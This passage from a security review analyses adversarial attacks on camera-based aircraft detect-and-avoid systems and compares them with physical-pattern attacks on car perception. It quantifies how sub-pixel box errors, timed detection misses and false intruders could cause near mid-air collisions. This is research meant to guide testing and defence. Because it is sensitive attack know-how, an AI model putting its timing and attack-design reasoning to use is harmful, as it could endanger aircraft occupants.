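A different attack could change only a detection's displacement. If the displacement always pointed to an empty part of the sky, every detection would start a new track. The system would detect the aircraft in every frame but never build up the history it needs to calculate velocity or tCPA. A test that counted only detections would miss the problem. Lin and colleagues propose, but did not test, a related change to their attack for CenterTrack, whose displacement method AirTrack builds on.

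| Attack | What it exploits | Likely relevance to AirTrack |
|---|---|---|
| Tracker hijacking | Overlap with a Kalman prediction | A version that also changes the displacement might work |
| Track swapping, Lin and colleagues | Similar position or appearance of overlapping objects | Needs a second object close to the intruder in the image |
| AdvTraj | Straight-line motion prediction | Weak, because AirTrack estimates displacement from the images |
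| Query flooding | A fixed number of queries | No queries, but the limit of four crops is a similar bottleneck |
| Memory corruption | Learned state passed between frames | None, unless a later version adds such a memory |

Swapping the tracks of two aircraft would matter less to a detect-and-avoid system than to a surveillance system, because the ownship must avoid both aircraft. But a swap could still combine detections from both aircraft in one track. If the first box came from a distant aircraft and the next from a nearer one, the apparent growth would make a collision seem imminent.

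One possible defence is to check each displacement against the track's earlier motion. The Kalman filter already holds that information, but AirTrack uses it only after matching.

### How a fraction of a pixel changes tCPA

An attacker can mislead the system without breaking the track at all. AirTrack estimates the time to closest point of approach from the growth of the bounding box:

tCPA = (tⱼ − tᵢ) / (√(aⱼ/aᵢ) − 1)

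aᵢ and aⱼ are the box's areas at times tᵢ and tⱼ. An object's width in the image is inversely proportional to its range, so if the box keeps its shape, √(aⱼ/aᵢ) equals Rᵢ/Rⱼ, the ratio of the earlier range to the later one. For an aircraft approaching head-on at constant speed, the formula gives the remaining distance divided by the closing speed.

Suppose a box grows from 10 to 10.5 pixels wide in one second. The ratio is 1.05, so tCPA is 1/0.05 = 20 s. A small helicopter about 1 km away and closing at 46 m/s would look roughly like this. The next table shows how a small error in the second measurement changes tCPA.

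| Second width measured | Estimated tCPA |
|---|---|
| 10.1 px | 100 s |
| 10.25 px | 40 s |
| 10.5 px (correct) | 20 s |
| 11 px | 10 s |

A quarter-pixel error doubles the estimate. A half-pixel error halves it in one direction and removes all sign of approach in the other. The detector can still report the aircraft with high confidence and a box that overlaps the true one almost perfectly, so the error would not show up in mAP.

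Ordinary errors may be just as large. A network that learned to copy the two standard circle sizes in AirTrack's training labels could make a box jump from 6 to 16 pixels as an aircraft approached. If the jump happened within one second, the formula would give a tCPA of 0.6 s. Ghosh and colleagues report errors for range and angular rate but not for tCPA, so its accuracy is unknown even without an attack.

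### What smoothing can repair

Averaging over more frames helps if the errors are independent. Suppose each width measurement has a typical error of 0.25 pixels. The growth between two measurements one second apart then has a typical error of 0.35 pixels, or 70% of the true growth in the example. Fitting a straight line to three seconds of measurements at ten frames a second reduces the error to about 10%, so most estimates fall near 18–22 s, but the system needs three seconds of tracking before it has a good estimate.

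Ghosh and colleagues do not say whether AirTrack smooths the box areas before applying the formula. A Kalman filter would reduce the effect of one bad frame but spread some of it over later frames. A median over several frames would remove an isolated error more completely, but it would not remove an error that affected most of those frames.

A persistent error does not always matter. If a perturbation makes every box 10% too wide, the error cancels out. If it adds one pixel to every box, the widths in the example become 11 and 11.5, and the estimate rises only from 20 to 22 s. An error that changes steadily is more dangerous, because it looks like real growth or hides it. If a perturbation narrows the box by another quarter of a pixel every second, averaging preserves the false trend.

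That kind of error is hard to sustain during an approach. In the example, the true box would be about 19 pixels wide after ten seconds, but the attacker would have to hold the box to about 13 pixels to keep the estimate near 40 s throughout. A system could look for this by comparing box growth with AirTrack's separate range estimate, which should be falling. But the same network produces both, so an attacker with access to its weights could try to change them together.

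## When does a lost track lead to a near mid-air collision?

A lost track leads to a near mid-air collision (NMAC) when the system finds the intruder again too late for the ownship to get out of the way. Misses earlier in the encounter usually do no harm, so an attack could hide an aircraft for more than ten seconds without causing an NMAC. In one set of simulated encounters, training a detector to avoid badly timed misses cut NMACs by 37%, although its recall hardly changed. Nobody appears to have run such a simulation with an attack on the detector.

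### How much time an attack has to use up

While the detector misses the intruder, the tracker has no detections to confirm a track, so the controller gives no alert and the ownship stays on course. When detection resumes, the ownship has less time left to avoid the intruder. If the manoeuvre takes longer than the time left, the two aircraft pass too close even though the system is working again.

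If two aircraft approach head-on at the same height, closing at 200 knots (about 103 m/s), the range falls from 2,000 m to 700 m in 12.6 s, or 126 frames at 10 frames per second. The intruder reaches the ownship 6.8 s later.

The ownship can avoid an NMAC by climbing 100 ft (30.5 m). This takes

t = d/v + v/(2a)

where d is the height to gain, v is the climb rate and a is the acceleration at the start of the climb. At 8 m/s, with an assumed acceleration of 2.5 m/s², the climb takes 5.4 s. Confirming the track over five frames adds about 0.5 s, so the detector has to find the intruder by the time it is about 610 m away.

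| Ownship's response | Time to gain 30.5 m | Latest range for first detection | Frames between 2,000 m and that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbs at 8 m/s | 5.4 s | 610 m | 135 |
| Climbs at 4 m/s | 8.4 s | 920 m | 105 |
| Climbs at 8 m/s after a 5 s delay | 10.4 s | 1,120 m | 85 |

The 5-second delay is the time that the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) allows for a pilot to respond, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025). A drone that waits for a remote pilot's approval might lose about as much time.

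With the fastest response, an attack that hides the intruder for all 126 frames down to 700 m does not cause an NMAC. It would have to last about nine frames longer to cause one. It would also have to work almost without a break, because three detections in five frames before the deadline are enough to confirm a track. With the slower climb, the deadline comes at 920 m, beyond the 700 m at which AirTrack detects aircraft reliably, so an NMAC could happen without any attack.

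After the deadline, another missed detection matters only if the ownship has already started to manoeuvre. ViSafe follows its original plan when it has no track, so losing the intruder halfway through a turn could send the ownship back towards the intruder. A painted pattern with detail visible only within 250 m could do little except disrupt a manoeuvre already under way, because the aircraft close that distance in 2.4 s at this speed.

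Slower encounters leave more time at the same range. Kapoor and colleagues expected to detect the six-rotor drone in their flight tests at only 287 m, but it closed head-on at 20 m/s, which left about 14 s. A light aircraft closing at 103 m/s would cover that distance in under 3 s.

### What an NMAC count measures

Simulators count NMACs instead of collisions so they can treat each aircraft as a point. Katz, Moss and colleagues put the probability that an NMAC results in a collision at less than 0.1. This estimate would not apply if someone were steering the intruder at the ownship.

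The size of the NMAC zone also varies. The standard 500 ft by 100 ft zone suits crewed aircraft, and researchers have proposed smaller zones for small drones, so NMAC counts from studies with different zones are not directly comparable. In both of the Stanford-led simulations described next, every encounter would end in an NMAC without avoidance, so the risk ratio for those encounters is the share that still end in an NMAC with avoidance.

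### Training a detector on the cost of a miss

Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, trained detectors to avoid the misses most likely to end in a near mid-air collision. A YOLOv5 detector looked for an intruder aircraft in images from the X-Plane 11 flight simulator. A controller loosely based on ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, then issued a command to climb, descend or make no change.

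They calculated the risk of a miss as follows:

1. They described each moment of an encounter by the aircraft's relative height and vertical speed, the previous command, and the time left before the aircraft lost horizontal separation.
2. They gave each encounter a final cost of 150 minus the height difference in metres, so the closest passes cost the most.
3. Working backwards one second at a time, they computed the expected final cost Q if the detector found the intruder at that moment, and again if it missed. They assumed that later misses would occur at the ordinary detector's usual rate.
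4. They subtracted one cost from the other to get the weight of a miss, w = Q(miss) − Q(detection).

A simpler calculation shows how the weight depends on timing. Suppose one detection is enough to avoid the intruder, and the detector has an independent 40% chance of finding it in each look. If ten useful looks remain after a miss, the chance of missing the intruder in all of them is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, compared with 60% if only one remains. A miss on the last useful look makes the NMAC certain, and any later miss changes nothing. Corso and colleagues' weights also peak when there is just enough time left to avoid the collision.

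They used these costs to change training in two ways. The first added a risk term to the detector's usual loss L:

L_new = L + λ × [p̂ × Q(detection) + (1 − p̂) × Q(miss)]

Here p̂ is the detector's confidence that an aircraft is present, and λ sets how much the risk term counts. Raising p̂ reduces the term in proportion to w, so training most strongly favors detection where a miss would be most dangerous. The other change was to generate more training images of high-weight situations.

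Each version was tested on 1,000 nearly head-on encounters with closing speeds of roughly 80–110 m/s. The near mid-air collision (NMAC) zone was 100 m horizontally by 50 m vertically.

| Training | NMACs compared with ordinary training | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Risk term added | Slightly fewer | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Risk-weighted images | 33% fewer | 0.39 | 0.77 |
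| Both | 37% fewer | 0.39 | 0.79 |

Recall and precision come from a separate set of images with intruders spread evenly across the view. The differences in recall are within the reported uncertainty, so the detectors became safer by finding aircraft at more useful moments rather than by finding more of them overall.

By the same reasoning, an attacker may be able to raise the NMAC rate considerably, while barely changing recall, by concentrating on the frames with the highest weights. The attacker might use the risk function to choose those frames.

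However, a persistent attack would change the weights themselves, because an early miss is nearly harmless only if the detector is likely to succeed later. Raising a setting, α, makes Corso and colleagues' calculation more pessimistic, from the average outcome at 0 to the worst possible sequence of misses at 1. In a simpler test, balancing a pendulum, training worked less well when α was too high. They suggest that no situation may look recoverable if the calculation always assumes the worst.

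The simulation also leaves out several effects of an attack. It has no tracker, so the controller treats each image separately. Errors in the size or position of the bounding box have no effect, because once the detector finds an intruder, the ownship gets the intruder's position and motion through an interrogation that a non-cooperative intruder would not answer.

### AVOIDDS: the same detector scored in two ways

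*AVOIDDS* (Smyers, Katz and colleagues, 2023) turned this approach into a public benchmark. Its 72,000 images, also from X-Plane 11, cover six cloud conditions, three types of aircraft and the areas around four US airports. Only 37% of the intruders are more than 500 m away.

The team trained a YOLOv8 detector on 64,800 of the images and tested it on the rest. They also trained a comparison detector on 6,944 images from good conditions near Palo Alto.

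The main detector's mAP was 0.979 for intruders within 150 m, 0.942 from 150 to 500 m and 0.714 beyond that. It was 0.884 for intruders above the ownship and 0.847 for those below. The detector scored slightly higher in broken cloud (0.888) than in clear weather (0.856), perhaps because intruders blended into the terrain in clear air or stood out better against pale cloud. Low stratus cloud was the hardest weather condition, at 0.783.

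Smyers and colleagues then ran each detector through 8,640 simulated encounters, split equally among the conditions. Both aircraft flew at 60–70 m/s, and the controller could command climbs and descents. The table compares the two kinds of result. An alert is any command to manoeuvre.

| Detector and condition | mAP | Encounters ending in an NMAC | Time steps with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main, all conditions | 0.866 | 14.3% | 18.7% |
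| Comparison, all conditions | 0.764 | 16.5% | 19.1% |
| Main, clear weather | 0.856 | 15.8% | 18.1% |
| Main, stratus | 0.783 | 14.2% | 18.5% |
| Main, Boeing 737-800 | 0.983 | 14.1% | 28.0% |
| Main, King Air C90 | 0.852 | 13.2% | 15.6% |
| Main, Cessna Skyhawk | 0.750 | 15.7% | 12.4% |

The detector with the better overall mAP also had fewer NMACs, but detection scores do not predict well how NMACs differ between conditions. mAP was lower in stratus than in any other cloud condition, but stratus did not cause more NMACs than clear weather. The detector found nearly every Boeing in the test images, yet encounters with the Boeing were no safer than those with the King Air.

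Large differences in mAP sometimes led to little or no difference in NMACs. That finding is more reliable than the reversals, which are not strong evidence that stratus is safer than clear weather, or the King Air safer than the Boeing. With 1,440 encounters in each cloud condition, the 1.6-point difference between clear weather and stratus has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so it could easily be chance.

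Part of the explanation is that mAP gives a miss the same weight whether the ownship has 20 seconds or one second left to avoid the intruder. Tighter boxes also raise mAP, but they make no difference in this simulator because the ownship obtains the intruder's exact position after any detection. ViSafe works out position from the image, so a badly placed box could matter much more there than its effect on mAP suggests.

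The Boeing result also suggests that some NMACs have causes other than missed detections. The system spent far more time alerting against the Boeing, but about 14% of encounters with it still ended in an NMAC. Some intruders may have been outside the camera's view, or the ordered manoeuvre may have been too weak or too late. Repeating the encounters with perfect detection would show how many NMACs a better detector could prevent and how many an attacker could add.

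### From detection by range to collision risk

A detector's results at each range are more useful than a single mAP figure for estimating the NMAC rate. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, describe detection with a straight line:

P(detection at range r) = y₀ × (1 − r/x₀), for ranges from 200 to 1,000 m

The model counts no detections outside those ranges. The study combined 441 versions of this line with eight camera fields of view and simulated 10,000 encounters for each combination, more than 35 million in total. It identified the combinations that kept the chance of a near mid-air collision below 0.3 and developed a search method that finds most of them with far fewer simulations.

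Researchers could use this method to estimate the effect of an attack. With y₀ = 1, for example, an attack that reduced detection at 700 m from 77% to 30% would lower x₀ from 3,000 to 1,000 m. But the line gives only an average detection rate at each range, so it cannot show whether the misses are scattered or last for whole encounters.

### Searching for the worst case

An attack on the whole system would aim to bring the aircraft together, not just to reduce a detection score. With a separate perturbation δₜ for each frame, the attacker would try to

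minimise the smallest separation during the encounter, subject to ‖δₜ‖∞ ≤ ε in every frame

Attacking a sequence of images is harder than attacking a single image, because each perturbation changes the ownship's path and therefore the images that follow. The attacker can leave harmless frames unchanged, which would make the attack less noticeable.

In a 2020 study cited by Corso and colleagues, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer searched for sequences of image perturbations that made a camera-guided aircraft taxi system fail. They used adaptive stress testing, which learns by trial and error which disturbances lead to failure. Collision avoidance systems were among the first uses of this method, according to Katz, Moss and colleagues. However, no published study appears to have applied it to the images of a camera-based detect-and-avoid system.

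*AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) searched for natural conditions that cause AirTrack to fail. A language model chose a time of day, cloud cover, background, season and type of weather from 1,440 possible combinations. An image generator drew each scene, software added an aircraft moving along a recorded track, and AirTrack processed the result. A statistical model used earlier failures to predict which other combinations might cause one, and sometimes overrode the language model's choice. Overriding it with choices based on these predictions found failures faster than overriding it with random ones.

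AutoODD can therefore be used to look for conditions an attacker might wait for. However, it does not alter pixels to fool the network, and it counts AirTrack failures, not NMACs. Its scenes are also generated, so a failure might come from an oddity in the image that no real camera would record.

An attacker who controls the intruder can change its path too. Kapoor and colleagues assume the intruder flies straight at constant speed and does not react to the ownship, and both Stanford-led simulations also use straight paths. These studies could therefore underestimate the NMAC rate for an intruder that turns to follow its target.

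*An Optimal Bearing-Only-Information Strategy for Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020) describes a controller that accounts for an intruder trying to get closer. It uses only the direction to the intruder, so a false range estimate would not affect it. In simulations starting at 2,000 m, it avoided an NMAC in every case but one, in which the ownship held its course while another aircraft overtook it. But at a closing speed of 103 m/s, an attack that delayed detection to 700 m would cut the time available by almost two-thirds compared with detection at 2,000 m.

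### What a false intruder costs

Corso and colleagues say that false detections affect a system's efficiency but not its collision risk. This is reasonable for a simulation with only two aircraft, but in shared airspace an unnecessary manoeuvre can bring the ownship closer to a third aircraft.

A single false alarm usually does little harm. The drone uses some extra time and battery power, then returns to its route. Repeated false alarms are more serious. Katz, Moss and colleagues warn that they can distract pilots and make them distrust the system. TCAS has had this problem in busy airspace, where it issues many alerts about aircraft that pose no real danger.

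Clouds can cause false alarms without an attacker. *A Novel Technique for Rejecting Non-Aircraft Artefacts* (2019) tested detection rules on 15 flights in which a Cessna 172 and a drone approached each other. In one flight, cloud produced a peak in the detection signal soon after frame 100, but the real aircraft did not appear until frame 680.

A false alarm could also cause a conflict. Suppose the ownship climbs at 8 m/s for ten seconds to avoid an aircraft that does not exist. Allowing for acceleration, it gains about 67 m. Another aircraft that was 76 m (250 ft) above it, at the edge of the vertical limit for staying well clear, is now only 9 m above it. If that aircraft is also within 152 m horizontally, the false alarm has caused an NMAC.

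This is unlikely to happen by chance in quiet airspace. With one aircraft per 100 km² at the relevant heights, moving at 60 m/s relative to the ownship, the chance that it comes within 152 m horizontally during those ten seconds is about one in 400. The chance of an NMAC is lower still, because the aircraft would also have to be at nearly the same height at that moment, and the ownship might detect and avoid it. An attacker could raise the chance by placing a pattern near an airfield, where there is more traffic.

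A false intruder could also stop the ownship from avoiding a real one. ACAS X, which can accept tracks from cameras, scores each possible manoeuvre against every intruder separately. It keeps the worst score for each manoeuvre, then chooses the manoeuvre whose worst score is best. The table gives an invented example, with a real intruder on the left and a false one on the right, where higher scores are better.

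| Manoeuvre | Score against the real intruder | Score against the false intruder | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | −10 | −1 | −10 |
| Fly straight | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Turn right | −1 | −10 | −10 |

The false intruder causes the system to fly straight, which is much less safe than the right turn it would otherwise make. Katz, Moss and colleagues give a similar example with two real intruders at equal distances on either side. The system also does not manoeuvre in that case, which is sensible because both aircraft exist.

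Existing tests of camera systems provide little evidence about these risks. Kapoor and colleagues tested encounters between two aircraft. AVOIDDS includes a real intruder in every encounter, so its alert rate does not measure false alarms. Returning to the route after an avoidance manoeuvre can also create a conflict. Katz, Moss and colleagues describe safe automatic return as an active research problem for uncrewed aircraft.

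## How do these attacks differ from attacks on car perception?

Researchers have tested attacks on complete driving systems, including production cars, but there is no such evidence for complete detect-and-avoid systems. The car tests show that an attack can fool a detector in many frames without changing what the car does. This result may not apply to aircraft. An intruding aircraft has much less surface to paint than a road sign, which makes an attack harder, but it also keeps moving, so a system can't simply rely on its last known position.

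### Does a change of distance defeat a printed pattern?

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that adversarial perturbations usually stop working as the camera's distance and angle change. They computed perturbations for photographs of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 m, roughly equivalent to viewing a full-size sign from a few metres away. Under their iterative attack, a YOLO detector found the perturbed signs 45% as often as clean ones at 0.5 m, but 96% as often at 1.5 m. They also drove towards larger printed signs with a camera on the windscreen, and the detector rarely misidentified them.

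Lu and colleagues attributed this to the camera losing the pattern's fine detail at longer range. However, they had computed each pattern from a single image, without preparing it for other distances. By contrast, a coarser pattern they tested, designed to fool a sign classifier, had more effect at the longer distance, cutting the detector's relative success to 70% at 0.5 m and to 23% at 1.5 m. They left open whether someone could make a pattern that worked under most viewing conditions.

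Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, made one by including those conditions in the optimisation. At each step, they pasted the sign onto varied backgrounds at random sizes, positions and rotations, then adjusted the pattern to reduce

average of L(f(image with the sign), chosen wrong class) + c × (difference from a normal sign)²

A smaller c allows a more conspicuous pattern. The attackers changed only the red part of the sign so that people could still read it, and they had the weights of the Faster R-CNN detector.

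They photographed the printed signs indoors from 15 positions, 5 to 40 ft away. The best pattern made the detector report a person in 13 photographs (87%), and in 14 (93%) the detector's top result was something other than a stop sign. A less conspicuous version succeeded in only 13%.

The indoor distances are too short to show whether a car would stop, because a car at 30 mph needs about 15 m to brake, more than the 40 ft (12 m) tested indoors. The team's outdoor videos are better evidence because they start about 200 ft away. The detector recognised an ordinary stop sign in every frame, but the three patterned signs beside it in only one frame out of 1,217. However, the car was travelling at 5 to 15 mph, and the team did not connect the detector to a driving system.

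The patterns often failed on other networks. When the pattern was optimised to cause any wrong answer, six of seven other detectors still found a stop sign in all 15 indoor photographs. ShapeShifter showed that distance does not always defeat a printed pattern, but only for an attacker who has the detector's weights.

### From the detector to the brakes

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether such attacks make a car run a stop sign. They printed signs from earlier attacks and filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m, then measured how often each detector found the sign in each distance band. In a driving simulator, they randomly removed detections to match the measured rates and passed the rest to a tracker, planner and controller.

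The five combinations of attack and detector hid the sign in about 45% of frames on average, and the most effective hid it in 71%. None made the car run the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The attacks worked mainly at long range, where the detectors often missed even a clean sign. Under one attack, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90% of frames at 15–20 m, just before a car travelling at 30 mph had to brake, so the tracker was already following the sign by then.

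This result depends on the tracker and the brakes. In further tests of one attack at 35 mph, the car never ran the stop sign when it could brake at 6 m/s², but it ran the sign in 20–50% of runs when it braked at 3.4 m/s². At the lower rate, the car needs about 36 m to stop, but the attack hid the sign in every frame beyond 35 m.

The simulation may also favour the tracker, because it treats misses as independent from frame to frame, which is unlikely with a fixed pattern.

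Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances that affect braking. Their method, SysAdv, makes two changes:

1. It optimises the pattern only for distances between the minimum braking distance and the farthest point at which the detector can find a clean sign.
2. It gives more weight to small signs within that range. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign is s pixels wide is proportional to 1/s², so the camera records many more frames of a small, distant sign than of a large, near one.

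The next table shows how often the car ran the sign in ten runs. It includes only speeds at which the car always stopped for a clean sign. RP₂ and FTE are two of the earlier attacks.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
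| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The 10% result also required smoothing the pattern. A faster car is easier to attack because it has to start braking farther away, where the redesigned patterns work better.

The original failures were also specific to stop signs. The car hit a simulated pedestrian wearing an existing adversarial T-shirt in about 47% of runs on average, even without the redesign. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) uses the stop-sign result to argue for testing complete systems on real hardware, but also cites work in which patterns on the road made lane-centring systems leave their lane before a driver could react.

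### Tests on production cars

A car maker's detector is normally secret, so an attacker has to design the pattern using a substitute detector. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on four recent production cars. They combined three published attacks, two substitute detectors and two types of sign, and drove past each patterned sign three times at 5 mph.

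Of the 30 combinations, 28 never hid the sign. The other two hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The original papers reported an average success rate of about 52% when these attacks were transferred to other research models.

The team found that three of the four cars remember a sign until they pass it. In one test, they showed a sign for a second, removed it for a minute and then drove past the spot. The cars still responded as though it were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed every time the car could detect it, whereas a false sign has to be detected only once. If there are m separate opportunities and the attack succeeds in each with probability p, then

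P(hide a real sign) = pᵐ

P(create a false sign) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p = 0.5 and m = 5, the chance of hiding a sign is 3%, but the chance of creating one is 97%.

Memory can't fully explain the cars' resistance, because the car without it resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the only car the attacks fooled had memory. Differences between the substitute models and the cars' own detectors probably mattered too.

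False signs have since worked much better. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make patterns that resembled advertisements or street art. The patterns caused two production cars to display speed-limit or children-crossing signs in 97% of runs, but the test does not show that either car would have braked.

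In a separate simulation, Ma, Wang and colleagues' false stop sign made a car stop in all ten runs, while three earlier patterns never did. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to range. In an outdoor comparison with one of the earlier patterns, a detector recognised the new pattern from 30 m and the earlier one only from about 15 m.

Work published in 2026 has looked for attacks that transfer better or last longer, using research detectors and simulations:

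- Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised one patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. On everyday photographs, it reduced the mAP of a third detector, SSD, to 32%, compared with 56% for a random-noise patch. A patch made using only YOLOv5 reduced it to 37%, so adding a second detector helped modestly.
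- In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker drives in front of the victim's car and displays a series of patches to steer it to a new destination. This worked on 34 of 39 simulated routes.

### Car and aircraft compared

*PHANTOM* (2025) describes a 90° camera field of view as typical of production cars. If the image is 1,920 pixels wide, the focal length is 960 / tan 45° = 960 pixels. A 30-inch (0.76 m) stop sign is then 49 pixels wide at 15 m, the braking distance at 30 mph, and 37 pixels wide at 20 m, the braking distance at 35 mph.

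For the aircraft, the table uses the earlier example of a small helicopter approaching head-on at 103 m/s. An ownship that climbs at 8 m/s has to detect the helicopter by the time it is about 610 m away. For the car, the sign is assumed to stand 4 m to one side of the camera.

| | Car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph | Ownship approaching an intruder | Effect on the airborne attack |
|---|---|---|---|
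| Footprint at the decision range | 49 px wide, about 2,000 px in area | 16 px across the diagonal, about 130 px in area | Harder to use a detailed pattern, but less contrast to remove |
| Time visible before the decision | 2.2 s, from 45 m | 13.5 s, from 2,000 m | Harder to hide the target throughout |
| Closing speed | 13 m/s | 103 m/s | Easier, because the ownship must act while the target is still small |
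| Background | Road, trees and buildings | Usually sky, sometimes cloud or ground | Depends on the attack and the background |
| Access to the target's surface | Unattended sign in a public place | The attacker needs control of the intruder | Harder |
| Viewing angle | Changes from about 5° to 15° | Almost constant if both aircraft fly straight | Easier |
| Other sensors | A stored map may include the sign | Often none that detects a silent aircraft | Easier |
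| Safe fallback | Slow down or stop; a driver may take over | Land, hover or turn away, but the intruder keeps moving | Easier to cause harm |

The difference in footprint depends partly on whether the system shrinks its images. If a car's detector shrinks each frame to 640 pixels wide, the sign is only 16 pixels wide, about the same as the helicopter's diagonal in AirTrack's full-size image. But an attacker can cover the whole sign because it is a flat panel, whereas the front of an aircraft's cabin is only a few pixels wide at this range.

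The difference in time may also be smaller in practice than it looks, because detectors often miss distant targets even without an attack. YOLOv5 found a clean stop sign in over 95% of frames only within about 25 m, which leaves 0.75 s before a car at 30 mph has to brake. AirTrack's recall passes 95% at 700 m, which leaves about 0.9 s before the helicopter reaches 610 m. However, an attacker still has to prevent earlier, less reliable detections from establishing a track.

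An aircraft's apparent size also changes less during the period that matters, with its width growing about 3.3 times between 2,000 and 610 m. In one simulation by Wang, Luo and colleagues, a pattern optimised for a similar ratio, from 30 to 100 pixels, hid a sign in 71% of frames on average, compared with 52% for a pattern optimised for 30 to 416 pixels. However, the helicopter's diagonal grows only from 5 to 16 pixels and is below 7.5 pixels for half of that time. An attack designed like SysAdv would therefore have to work mostly at sizes that leave almost no room for detail.

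Some attacks on car perception don't work when the viewing angle stays constant. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed pattern on a car that is meant to make another car brake hard. As the viewing angle changes, the pattern pushes the detected box farther from the car's true position in successive frames. An intruder on a straight collision course shows nearly the same side throughout, so a pattern on the aircraft would have to rely on the change in size instead.

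### What needs a separate test in the air

Some production cars are protected by storing the position of a stop sign they have detected, since the sign will still be there several seconds later. That kind of memory would be of little use to an ownship, which can extrapolate a moving intruder's track only briefly after it stops detecting the intruder. The failure of the original attacks to make a car run a stop sign therefore does not show that an ownship would avoid an intruder.

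Production cars' resistance to hiding attacks doesn't show that a detect-and-avoid product would resist them either. The product has a different detector, and a car maker's choice to have its cars remember signs doesn't show how that detector would respond to a pattern. ShapeShifter's high success rates are equally weak evidence that painting an aircraft would work, because the team had the detector's weights and a large, flat target.

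Attacks that create false aircraft also need their own tests. A brief detection can be enough for a car to register a false sign because real signs stand still, whereas a false aircraft may have to persist for several frames and appear to be on a path that requires avoidance. Counting the false speed limits shown on a car's display cannot measure the risk of an unnecessary manoeuvre near other aircraft.
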